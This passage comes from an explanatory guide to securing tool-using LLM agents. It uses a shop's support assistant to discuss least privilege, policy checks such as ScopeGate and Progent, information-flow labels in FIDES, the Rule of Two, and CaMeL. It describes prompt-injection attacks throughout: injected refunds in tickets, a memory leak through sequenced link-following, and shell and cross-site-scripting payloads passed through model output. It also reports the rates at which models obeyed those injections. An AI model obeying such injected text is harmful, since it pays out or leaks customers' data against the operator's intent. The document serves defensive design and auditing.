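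A model is more useful where no list exists. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model read the user's request and write rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then blocks any call the rules don't allow. After each tool result, the model may propose new rules, and a logic solver checks whether they would allow anything the old ones didn't. If so, they need approval; otherwise, they take effect immediately. Only 6% of the updates in the paper's tests needed approval.

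On AgentDojo, attacks on the whole system succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The result is impressive under that condition, but the approval step, which supplies the formal guarantee, contributed nothing to it. The 1.0% reflects how rarely the injections misled the rule-writing model. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate on AgentDojo was zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises the design on similar grounds, since hostile text in a tool result may lead the update step to relax the rules. It also notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's written replies.

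Progent derives its first rules from the user's request, which it treats as trusted. At the shop, that request is the ticket, so if a customer asks for her neighbour's account, a model that follows the ticket faithfully would write a rule that permits access to it.

Noyan's proposal avoids this by combining the methods. A role sets the maximum rights, a classifier selects those the task needs, and further rules forbid dangerous combinations. For the shop, the maximum would be the signed-in customer's own records and £100 per order. A model could then grant less for a given ticket, and its worst mistake would be to grant the full maximum.

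### The permission table

An auditor can record the answers in a table with a row for each tool and columns for the rights it holds, the rights it needs, and everyone who can write text that the model reads. The rights held should be read from the credentials themselves, such as the database's list of grants, the token's scopes and the payment company's settings. Design documents are not a

safe source, because a stated limit may not match the real one, as with the connections that described themselves as read-only. The rights needed come from the tasks the shop wants done. For outsiders in the third column, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives a useful starting list, which includes web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets and code repositories.

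This is the table for the shop as first built, when the assistant answers a customer's ticket.

| Tool | Rights held | Rights needed | What the customer may bring about | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Any order | Her orders | Seeing her own orders | Everybody else's orders |
| Read an account | All 40,000 accounts | Her account | Seeing her own account | 39,999 accounts |
| Issue a refund | Any amount on any order | Up to £100 on one of her orders | A refund that the returns policy allows | Larger sums, other people's orders |
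| Send an email | Any address | Her address | A reply to herself | Every other address |

Let $H$ be the rights the integration holds, $N$ the rights its task needs, and $A$ what the least entitled person who can influence the model is allowed to bring about. The shop should remove the rights in $H \setminus N$, which the integration holds but doesn't need. The rights in $N \setminus A$ are harder to handle because the task needs them, but someone who can influence the model isn't entitled to them. Each of these rights needs a check outside the model, often on the arguments of the call.

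The refund row has such a remainder. After the shop limits the right to refunds of up to £100 on the customer's own orders, she could still get money back for a dish that arrived intact, because no scope can restrict refunds to damaged dishes. The remainder grows if couriers can add remarks to delivery records, because a remark could lead to a refund that the courier isn't entitled to bring about.

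The auditor should fill in a separate table for each task. When a member of staff asks for a summary, the "needed" column in the refund row is empty, so the entire refund right is excess. Removing that right for the task stops the injected £80 refund, regardless of the text in the ticket.

Reviewing the rights one row at a time misses combinations. An integration that can read any account and email any address can send any customer's details to anyone, which nobody at the shop is allowed to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage, across all of an organisation's agents, and using the results to decide where to add approvals or redesign permissions. Four tools make only six pairs, so the auditor can check them by hand. It also helps to record when each right ends, because the customer's token would expire in 15 minutes, whereas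 the service account's password works until somebody changes it.

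## Complete mediation: checking every action before it runs

The support assistant needs the right to issue refunds, so removing excess rights can't determine whether it should pay a particular one. Deciding that requires complete mediation, which here means checking every tool call against current rights before it runs.

### Four questions about two refunds

Suppose the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination, and the model proposes two calls while handling customers' tickets. One refunds £45 to the card used to pay for the order, and the other refunds £4,500 to a bank account the shop has no record of. Each call raises four questions, which developers often treat as one.

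| Question | £45 to the card on file | £4,500 to a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund tool available to the assistant? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the arguments well formed? | Yes | Yes |
| May this principal cause this refund, with these values, now? | Yes | No |
| Is the refund wise? | Only if the goods were really damaged | No |

A list of tools is enough to answer the first question. A schema, which describes the form each argument must take, is enough to answer the second, and both 45 and 4,500 pass that check. Answering the third requires the shop's rules and records. If the assistant may refund up to £100 on the customer's own order, to the card that paid for it, the call for 4,500 fails on both amount and destination. The shop's original code made only the first two checks.

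### What three frameworks check by default

Many developers use a framework's loop to run tool calls instead of writing their own, and they can easily assume that the framework also checks permissions. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested that assumption in June 2026 by reading the source code of three products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are open-source frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

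The audit examined whether, in fixed, publicly identified versions of the code, ordinary code checks the actual argument values of each of the model's tool calls against a policy before the call runs, and refuses the call if it can't decide. None of the three did this by default, though all three limited which tools were available.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name in the model's output, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. A developer can attach a callback, a function that the framework runs to report the call, but its return value can't reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. If no such tool exists, the model receives a "not found" result, and nothing treats the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a key with limited permissions.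 Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplied.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by connecting real LangChain tools to a simulated merchant payment system. A fixed output, standing in for a misled model, contained a request to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's normal path made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

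This isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call it one. LangChain's developers can't know that a particular shop has a £100 limit, so they leave that rule to whoever builds the integration. That is reasonable as long as the builder knows the rule is left to them. For an auditor, the use of a well-known framework is no evidence that any part of the system checks the third question.

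Models vary widely in how often they would propose such a call. In a companion test of 27 models, the injected instruction looked like a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call 60.3% of the time on average, while the 15 flagship models did so 18.9% of the time. These are attack success rates for the model alone, since the test environment blocked any real effect. The injection's wording also mattered, with GLM-4.7 going from 28.3% with a crude injection to 100% with one that fitted the task. One person wrote the scenarios, and both groups had models far above their average, so the gap between the groups is only a rough guide. But a shop with thousands of tickets has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model.

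### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic also built a policy check, ScopeGate, that receives each proposed call before the tool does. No model takes part in its decision, which has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. **Authorisation.** Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value on that argument's list of permitted values.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary finite number between zero and the ceiling.
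4. **Idempotency.** An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the policy requires one, trusted software must have supplied it.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only a call that has passed every earlier stage, and it treats any error as a refusal.

The £4,500 refund fails at the second stage because the new account isn't on the list. With a ceiling of £100, it would have failed at the third stage anyway.

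The published algorithm has two gaps that would matter to the shop. It blocks any tool the policy omits, but it checks an argument only if the policy has a list for it. If the shop lists the permitted destinations but not the permitted currencies, a refund of 100 passes in any currency the payment company accepts. The algorithm also applies the ceiling to each call separately, so it can't enforce the shop's limit of £100 per order.

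To enforce a per-order limit, the check must keep track of earlier refunds. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language with quotas that each permitted call reduces, even if the tool then fails and the outcome is unknown. If an order has £100 of its quota left and the payment company times out during a £90 refund, only £10 remains, whether or not the customer received the money. An honest customer may then need help from staff, but an attacker can't use failed payments to get extra refunds.

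### The tests and the number that wasn't one

Mellafe Zuvic ran 48 prepared attacks against ScopeGate. Some disguised an account name with invisible characters or look-alike letters. Others used the wrong type of data, altered a tool's name, left out the idempotency key or supplied strange amounts. The final version of ScopeGate allowed none of them.

An earlier version had let one strange amount through. Computer arithmetic includes a special value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Asking whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to anything always gives "false". With $a$ for the amount and $c$ for the ceiling, a naive check refuses a call if

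$$a > c$$

NaN is not greater than 100, so the check doesn't refuse it. The corrected version allows a call only if

$$a \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le a \le c$$

and NaN fails that. For ordinary refunds the two rules agree. They differ on values that nobody expected, including a refund of minus £50, which the naive rule also accepts. A real payment company would probably have rejected NaN, but the check existed so that the shop wouldn't have to depend on that.

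This bug is arguably the paper's most useful result. ScopeGate is short and was written with attacks in mind, yet testing still found a hole in it. An auditor should therefore test a policy check with malformed values as well as read its code.

In the adaptive test, a model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls, which went through. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate test with two models.

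The zeros are not very surprising, because exact comparison against a list with one permitted account rejects every other account, however persuasive the attacker is. The tests mainly show that the code makes this comparison correctly. They provide little evidence of how often a realistic policy would block honest customers, since 10 calls are too few and the policy was so simple. The payments were simulated, one person designed both the defence and the tests, and a run without failures can't prove that the failure rate is zero. Mellafe Zuvic leaves longer attacks and testing by outsiders to future work.

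### Whether the defaults have changed

The finding appears to stand for LangChain and LlamaIndex. LangChain's *Changelog* for September 2026 describes tool labels, such as a hint that a tool is destructive, which developers can use to require approval. The tool's supplier provides the label, so it is only as reliable as the supplier. LangChain's *Human in the loop* explains how to pause a call for review depending on its arguments, such as any refund above £50, but the developer has to set this up. LangChain's documentation also lists a hook that runs around each tool call, where a developer could add a policy check. Neither the November releases in Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* nor the August release in LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* lists a new default check on argument values.

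Stripe has gone further, though in its own service and not in the toolkit code that the audit covered. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator can have the service hold a refund for review or block it. The rule can depend on the amount, who made the request, or how many requests arrived within a certain time. Stripe released these controls as a public preview in April 2026, before the audit.

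A shop that used Stripe could block every refund above £100 in Stripe itself, where text in a ticket can't change the limit. Stripe's *API keys* explains that a key tagged as an agent's gets default rules, which cover refunds. An administrator can edit or delete those rules, and a payment key that the shop created earlier without the tag doesn't get them, so the auditor has to check both the key and the active rules in the shop's account. Even with the rules in place, Stripe can't check whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, because it never receives the ticket.

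Stripe's MCP server also shows that answering the first of the four questions may settle little. An agent using the server issues refunds through a general tool for writing data, which can also create coupons and update customers. A policy that allows or refuses this tool by name can't distinguish between those actions. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, whether Stripe requires human confirmation depends on the action and not only on the tool's name.

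### Rules that depend on who owns what

"This order belongs to this customer" is a relation between two records, and no schema can express it. Let $u$ be the signed-in customer, and let the model propose refunding amount $a$ on order $o$ to destination $d$. If $r(o)$ is the total that the shop has already refunded on the order, the policy check allows the call only if

$$\text{owner}(o) = u, \quad d = \text{card}(o), \quad a > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r(o) + a \le 100$$

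The model supplies only $o$, $a$ and $d$. The customer's identity, $u$, comes from the website's login, and the owner, card and refund total come from the shop's records. If the model could also fill in $u$, text in a ticket could cause it to enter the neighbour's identity, and the comparison would succeed.

Fixed lists can imitate such a rule. When a conversation starts, the website can put this customer's order numbers on ScopeGate's list of permitted values. A single list of all customers' orders wouldn't help, because it would include the neighbour's. Some companies sell services that store relations directly. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* gives the example of limiting an agent's task to posting in one chat channel.

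Checking ownership doesn't stop the injected £80 refund when a member of staff asked only for a summary, because the order does belong to the ticket's author. The money also goes to the right card, and the total is under £100. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds a test that would catch this refund. An argument is safe only if the user's request authorises its value and the value came from a permitted source. A request for a summary doesn't authorise a refund, so the call is blocked. The guarantee holds only if the software correctly identifies what the user asked for and where each value came from. Like Progent's rules, the test also does little when the customer's own ticket is the request.

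### Permissions that go stale

Suppose the assistant loads an employee's rights when she signs in at nine, and her manager removes her right to issue refunds at eleven. If the assistant relies on the nine o'clock copy, she can still issue them at noon. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended being sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. This shortcut is hardly worthwhile for an assistant, because looking up a right usually takes far less time than running the model.

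ScopeGate has a similar problem because Mellafe Zuvic requires its lists and ceilings to stay fixed for a whole conversation, so that nothing the model does can alter them. A right withdrawn during the conversation therefore remains in effect until the conversation ends. The shop can avoid this by fixing the rule that the order must belong to the customer, but looking up the order's current owner at every call.

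A tool call can change after the check. One way to ensure that the tool runs exactly the call an approver saw is to compare hashes, which act as fingerprints of the call. The system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* hashes the approved tool name and arguments, hashes them again just before running the tool, and blocks the call if the two hashes differ.

A matching hash proves that the call is the same, but the shop's records may have changed in the meantime. Suppose two tickets about one order arrive together and each leads to a £60 refund. Both checks find no earlier refund, so both pass and the shop pays £120. To prevent this, the database has to check the total and reserve the £60 in one step, before the payment company receives the request. Proofs about a policy check may not cover this case. *Agenra*, for instance, states its formal results for one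 call at a time.

Waiting for a person to approve an action makes the gap longer. Stripe keeps an approval request open for up to 14 days and completes the action automatically once a reviewer approves it. By then, staff may have already compensated the customer another way.

When a LangChain agent resumes after a review, the framework reruns the rule that called for the review. If the rule now finds that no review is necessary, the framework ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the answer was a rejection. For example, the shop might send a refund for review if the customer has already had one that day. If the agent pauses at 23:50 and the reviewer rejects the refund at 00:10, the rule runs again on a new day with no refunds in it, and the shop pays the refund. LangChain's documentation warns developers that the rule must give the same result both times, so an auditor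 should look for clocks and database lookups inside such rules. A separate policy check at the moment of payment should use current facts, but no change in those facts should undo a rejection.

### Why no rule may come from model output

If the model sets the refund ceiling for each ticket, an injection in a ticket that causes it to propose a £4,500 refund can also cause it to set the ceiling at £5,000. The check would then compare two values that both came from the injection. Mellafe Zuvic extends the ban to indirect routes, such as a list of permitted accounts that someone compiled from a model's summaries, or a policy file at an address the model can write to.

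Mellafe Zuvic even rules out using a model to draft the policy in advance, which seems too strict. If the model hasn't read any customer's text and a person reviews and fixes the rules before use, a ticket can't influence them. The reviewer may miss a mistake, but that is also true of rules a colleague wrote.

Other designs give the model a smaller role. *ActGov* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide whether an action runs, and a model only labels certain facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. This is much safer than letting a model write the rules. But when a label decides the outcome, an attacker can still get an action approved by tricking the model into choosing the wrong label. Ordinary code can often do the labelling instead, by recording each value's source when the value enters the system.

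*PolicyGuide* (2026) relies more on a model, which uses facts confirmed by other tools to judge whether the written policy's conditions for using a tool that changes data have been met. The surrounding software blocks the tool until the model judges that they have. This could help with conditions that are hard to write as code, such as whether a customer has explained what is wrong with the goods. But the software enforces the model's judgement even when it is wrong, so the shop should still check ownership and the £100 limit in ordinary code, whatever the model concludes about the other conditions.

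### Output that goes round the check

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) says that such a check should give the same decision for the same inputs, decide every valid case, refuse if the policy is unavailable, and sign a log entry for each decision. It also says that no tool should be able to run without an "allow". Code inside the check can't guarantee this last property, because the tool may be reachable by other routes. For example, if a nightly script also holds the payment key and acts on the model's output, it can issue refunds without going through the check.

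Model output can also affect other systems without looking like a tool call, such as when software passes it unchecked to a database, an operating system's command line (the shell) or a web page. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes this risk, and its main advice is to treat the model like any other user and validate its output.

How to protect a database depends on how much of the query the model writes. If the model supplies only an order number, a parameterised query stops the database from treating that input as a command. If it writes the whole query, as in a tool that lets staff ask questions about sales, parameterisation doesn't help, because the command itself comes from the model. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* analyses the structure of such queries and blocks, among other things, those that change data or chain several commands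 together. A query that reads all 40,000 customer records does neither, so the database login needs its own limits on which rows it can read.

A shell treats certain characters as instructions. Suppose the assistant resizes customers' photographs by pasting a file name from the model into a shell command. A semicolon in that name can end the command and start another, which runs with all the rights of the assistant's software. The policy check may have approved "resize a photograph" without checking the file name. To prevent this, the developer can start the resizing program directly, without a shell, and have the shop's code choose the file name.

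Showing an assistant's output on a web page can endanger whoever opens the page. Careful developers already stop a customer's ticket from running as code in an employee's browser, but they may trust the assistant's summary of the ticket because it comes from the shop's own system. If the summary repeats a script from the ticket and the page runs it, which is called cross-site scripting, the script can use the employee's login to do things the customer has no right to do.

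An image in the model's output can leak data. If the image's web address belongs to the attacker and contains a neighbour's postcode, the employee's browser sends the attacker the postcode when it loads the image. An outsider may therefore receive results even if only staff can see the assistant's output. The page should display model output as plain text, or at least remove scripts and load images only from the shop's own site.

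An auditor can test these routes without the model by replacing its output with harmless markers, such as a quotation mark in a query, a semicolon in a file name, or a script that only changes a heading's colour. If any marker takes effect, the software is running text that it should only store or display.

### A false claim for £90

A customer falsely claims that her £90 food mixer arrived broken. The order is hers, the refund would go to the card used to pay for it, and the shop hasn't refunded any of it before. This meets every condition in the ownership rule, so the policy check allows the refund. No injection took place, and the model may have behaved exactly as the shop intended.

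The check can't detect the lie because none of its inputs records the state of the mixer. *Agenra* notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from the policy, so the check also can't enforce any requirement that the shop forgot to write down.

The shop can turn part of the judgement into further rules. It might require a photograph for claims above £50, or send a customer's third claim in a year to staff. Code can count claims and confirm that a photograph exists, but staff still have to judge the photograph.

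## Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

A policy check examines one tool call at a time, so it can allow every call in a sequence whose combined effect should be blocked. In July 2026, Willison described such a leak, which Ayush Paul had found in Anthropic's Claude chat assistant. The assistant had memories of the user's earlier conversations and a tool for fetching web pages. To keep it from writing private details into a web address, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site that told the assistant to authenticate itself by following links to the user's profile, one letter at a time. Each link was permitted, and the order of the requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages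 it has fetched.

Similarly, when the assistant is working for an employee and emails one customer's details to another customer, each call is permitted. To catch either leak, the software has to track where the outgoing data came from.

### Labels on a ticket

Information flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where it may go. In its simplest form, each piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, "public" or "private". *SPA* (2026) traces these labels to two classic security models. Under Bell–LaPadula, sensitive data must not reach a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. Under Biba, less trustworthy data must not influence an action that requires more trustworthy data.

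When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter of their two labels of each kind. The table traces the ticket about the cracked casserole dish.

| Text in the model's input | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions and returns policy | Trusted | Public |
| The ticket | Untrusted | Private |
| Price and delivery date in the order record | Trusted | Private |
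| Delivery note the customer typed at checkout | Untrusted | Private |
| Anything the model writes after reading all of these | Untrusted | Private |

"Private" is too coarse for the shop, because a customer may see her own address but not her neighbour's. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a confidentiality label that lists everyone who may read the data. Only people on both lists may read a combination of two texts. For a reply that draws on the customer's ticket and the neighbour's account, that gives

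$$\{\text{customer}, \text{staff}\} \cap \{\text{neighbour}, \text{staff}\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

The customer isn't on the resulting list, so the software refuses to send her the email.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES around two policies. The agent takes a consequential action only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted, and it sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy would have stopped Paul's attack, because once the user's memories are in the model's input, everything the model writes counts as private to the user, including its choice of link.

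As the last row of the table shows, the integrity policy blocks every refund, including the £18 one, because everything the model writes after reading the ticket is untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When they added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack messaging tasks.

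### Three simple rules

Some security rules don't require labeling individual pieces of data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out, because an attacker can use that combination to steal data. The support assistant has all three, and removing any one would stop the theft. The ability to send data out is the hardest to remove completely, because even a link that the user clicks can carry data.

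If the shop removes the email tool and every other way to send data out, the assistant passes Willison's test. But a ticket can still trigger an £80 refund when an employee asks for a summary, because the attack doesn't need to send any data out. Willison offers the rule as a defence against data theft, and an auditor who used it as a general test would approve a dangerous assistant.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the refund. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

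- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, use a sensitive system and change state must have human approval or another reliable form of validation. For example, an assistant that has read a ticket can't issue a refund alone, because the ticket is untrusted text and the refund uses a sensitive system and changes state.

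The Rule of Two does not stop a shop's chat assistant from showing a customer her neighbour's account. Suppose the assistant has no refund or email tool but can still read all 40,000 accounts and answer the person typing. The travel assistant in Meta's example also answers the public and has access to private information, and Meta counts it as having only the first two properties once its actions and web requests are restricted. Answering the user evidently doesn't count as external communication. On that reading, the shop's assistant complies with the rule even though it can give a customer her neighbour's address. If answers did count, a person would have to approve every answer a chatbot gave customers from private records. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which would prevent this leak.

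The third rule, which David C cites from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This handles both the neighbour's account and the injected refund. Even if an employee starts the assistant, while it reads the customer's ticket it can do only what the customer is allowed to do.

However, lowering the assistant's privileges doesn't remove data it has already read. Suppose an employee asks about a parcel that went to the wrong house, and the assistant reads the neighbour's account before it opens the customer's ticket. Its privileges then drop, so it can't open any more accounts. But the neighbour's address is still in its input, and the customer is entitled to a reply. An injected instruction can make the assistant include the address in that reply, though the reader lists would block this.

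### Two models and six patterns

The assistant's labels become too strict because one model reads everything and also chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can request tool calls but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software connects them by storing the quarantined model's answers in named variables. For example, the privileged model can request a refund on `$ORDER` without receiving the text stored in `$ORDER`.

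*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes this arrangement among six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The last column of the table lists what remains possible.

| Pattern | How it works | Example at the shop | What injected text can still do |
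|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and receives no results | A ticket leads to a link to the customer's last order | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any results | An employee has a list of late orders emailed to her manager | Change what the email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, and another step combines the answers | Code counts how many of 30 tickets report breakage | Falsify the answer for its own ticket |
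| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads | An employee asks for the order number in a ticket | Change the value the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which can call quarantined models | An employee asks the assistant to handle a ticket | Change values and affect which of the program's branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's words before the model writes the answer | A question becomes a database query, and the model sees only the query and its result | Change the query |

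Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present a case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They suggest an action selector or context minimisation, and think the largest problem is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture. That ranking assumes login checks already keep customers away from one another's orders, which isn't true of the shop's original assistant.

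### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known system that follows the code-then-execute pattern is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of little progress against prompt injection.

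Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL version of the assistant to handle ticket 812 under the returns policy. The planner might write a program like this:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(812)
order   = reader("Which order is this about?", ticket)
damaged = reader("Does the customer report damage?", ticket)
record  = look_up_order(order)
if damaged == "yes":
    issue_refund(order, record.price)
reply   = reader("Draft a short reply", ticket, record)
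send_email(ticket.author, reply)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the parts that produce and run such a program:

1. The planner is a privileged model. It reads the employee's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python, without reading the ticket.
2. The interpreter is ordinary code. It runs the program and is the only part that calls tools.
3. The quarantined reader is a model without tools. The program calls it like a function to extract information from the ticket.
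4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record matters such as its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they aren't references that carry a right, as Hardy's capabilities are.
5. The policies are Python functions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policy on the arguments and their tags, and the call goes ahead only if the policy allows it.

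Suppose the ticket contains an instruction to email every account to an outside address. Even if the reader follows the instruction completely, it can only return a strange value for `order`, `damaged` or `reply`, because the program has no code that emails accounts and the reader can't add any.

The ticket can still do harm through those values. If it makes the reader return a neighbour's order number, the program looks up that order and drafts a reply from it. Only staff are allowed to read that reply, so the email policy blocks it. The refund needs a different policy, such as the ownership rule, which requires the order to belong to the ticket's author. Otherwise the shop would refund the neighbour for an undamaged purchase.

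### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

This guarantee holds even if an injection in every ticket succeeds against the reader. But control-flow integrity alone doesn't protect the values passed to the tools, which is why the policies are needed. It also doesn't protect against a planner that misinterprets an honest request, or against a dishonest user.

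The guarantee also has weaker mathematical support than its precise definition suggests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that no theorem proves that CaMeL's label tracking is sound, and that CaMeL's designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. FIDES has a theorem, but it covers only one fixed kind of agent loop.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets its planner open a variable and read the untrusted text inside, after which the planner's input counts as untrusted. This makes a policy check necessary. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, and FIDES without policy checks allowed 21. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring still counted three, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and concluded that none had succeeded.

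### The redesigned support assistant

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all trust the person making the request. That may be reasonable when an employee asks for a summary, but not when the request is a ticket written by a customer.

In the redesigned assistant, the planner therefore never reads ticket text, no matter who starts the job. It can't write a new plan for each customer's ticket, so it writes one plan for each common kind of ticket in advance, and a developer reviews and fixes the plans. A ticket then goes through five steps:

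1. The website supplies the customer's identity and a list of her orders.
2. A quarantined reader receives the ticket and the list. It returns a category (late parcel, damaged goods, question about returns, or other), one order from the list, and a yes or no on whether the customer reports damage.
3. Ordinary code selects the plan for that category. "Other" goes to staff.
4. The plan calls the tools. The refund amount comes from the order record, and the policy check enforces ownership, the £100 limit and the daily total.
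5. A second model writes the reply from the order record and the outcome, without the ticket or the delivery note. The software sends it only to the ticket's author.

For the casserole dish, the reader returns "damaged goods", 5512 and "yes". The plan finds the price of £18, the check allows the refund, and the customer gets her money. If another customer's ticket contains instructions to refund a set of pans, the reader may follow them and report the pans as damaged. But the injection no longer gives her any advantage, because she could have got the same result by falsely claiming that the pans were damaged.

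When an employee asks for a summary, the planner reads only the employee's words. Its plan fetches the ticket, has the reader summarise it, and displays the summary as plain text. The plan contains no refund call, so the injected £80 refund can't happen. The protection fails if the employee pastes the ticket into her request, because the planner then reads it. An auditor can look for less obvious ways for ticket text to reach the planner by repeating the invented-phrase test, this time searching the planner's logged input. Error messages deserve particular attention, because a failed order lookup could send the planner a message that quotes the ticket, which would break the separation.

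The redesign loses some work that the original assistant could do:

- It can't follow instructions in an attachment, such as an insurer's letter asking for three documents.
- It can't handle unusual combinations, such as a refund for one dish and a replacement for another delivered to a different address.
- It can't change its plan because of a courier's remark that the parcel is back at the depot.
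- Its replies can't respond to what the customer wrote, so a customer whose dish was a wedding present gets the same letter as everyone else.

Developers can recover some of this with narrower questions. If a customer reports that some of her six glasses broke, the reader could return a number from one to six, and the plan could refund her for that many glasses.

How much usefulness an organisation loses by keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools depends on its work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in 5.0% of office tasks and 10.0% of travel tasks, but in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. Support tickets are probably closer to the banking and Slack tasks, since the ticket determines what the shop should do, but many tickets fit a short list of categories.

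Few systems treat the requester as the attacker. FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), does, and it keeps its confidentiality checks in code that the agent can't influence. FIDES checks each tool call in ordinary code, so the paper's criticism that it leaves enforcement to the model is mistaken. But FIDES assumes an honest user, so it doesn't address attacks by the requester.

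### Is the loss of usefulness worth it?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The reduction can be larger for some types of task. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of the banking tasks it completes.

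Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is, because in practice it stops for human approval before each consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without that approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Unlike FIDES's planner, Prudentia's has access to the policies and can avoid steps that would break them.

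This is a good answer for a shop that would otherwise have staff approve every refund, but a weaker one for a shop that would let the assistant pay small refunds unsupervised. The experiment also assumes that calls that pass the policy need no human review. That is reasonable for injections, but a shop might also want a person to check for the model's own mistakes.

Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by letting a person endorse a text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The shop shouldn't allow endorsement for tickets, because if an employee endorsed one after a quick look, the system would trust every hidden instruction in it as much as her own request.

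Better models also complete more tasks under these restrictions. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both models are now old. Designers can also relax the rule that the reader gets no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the reading model call tools and restricts those calls once it has read untrusted data. At the shop, such a reader could look up the returns policy before opening the ticket.

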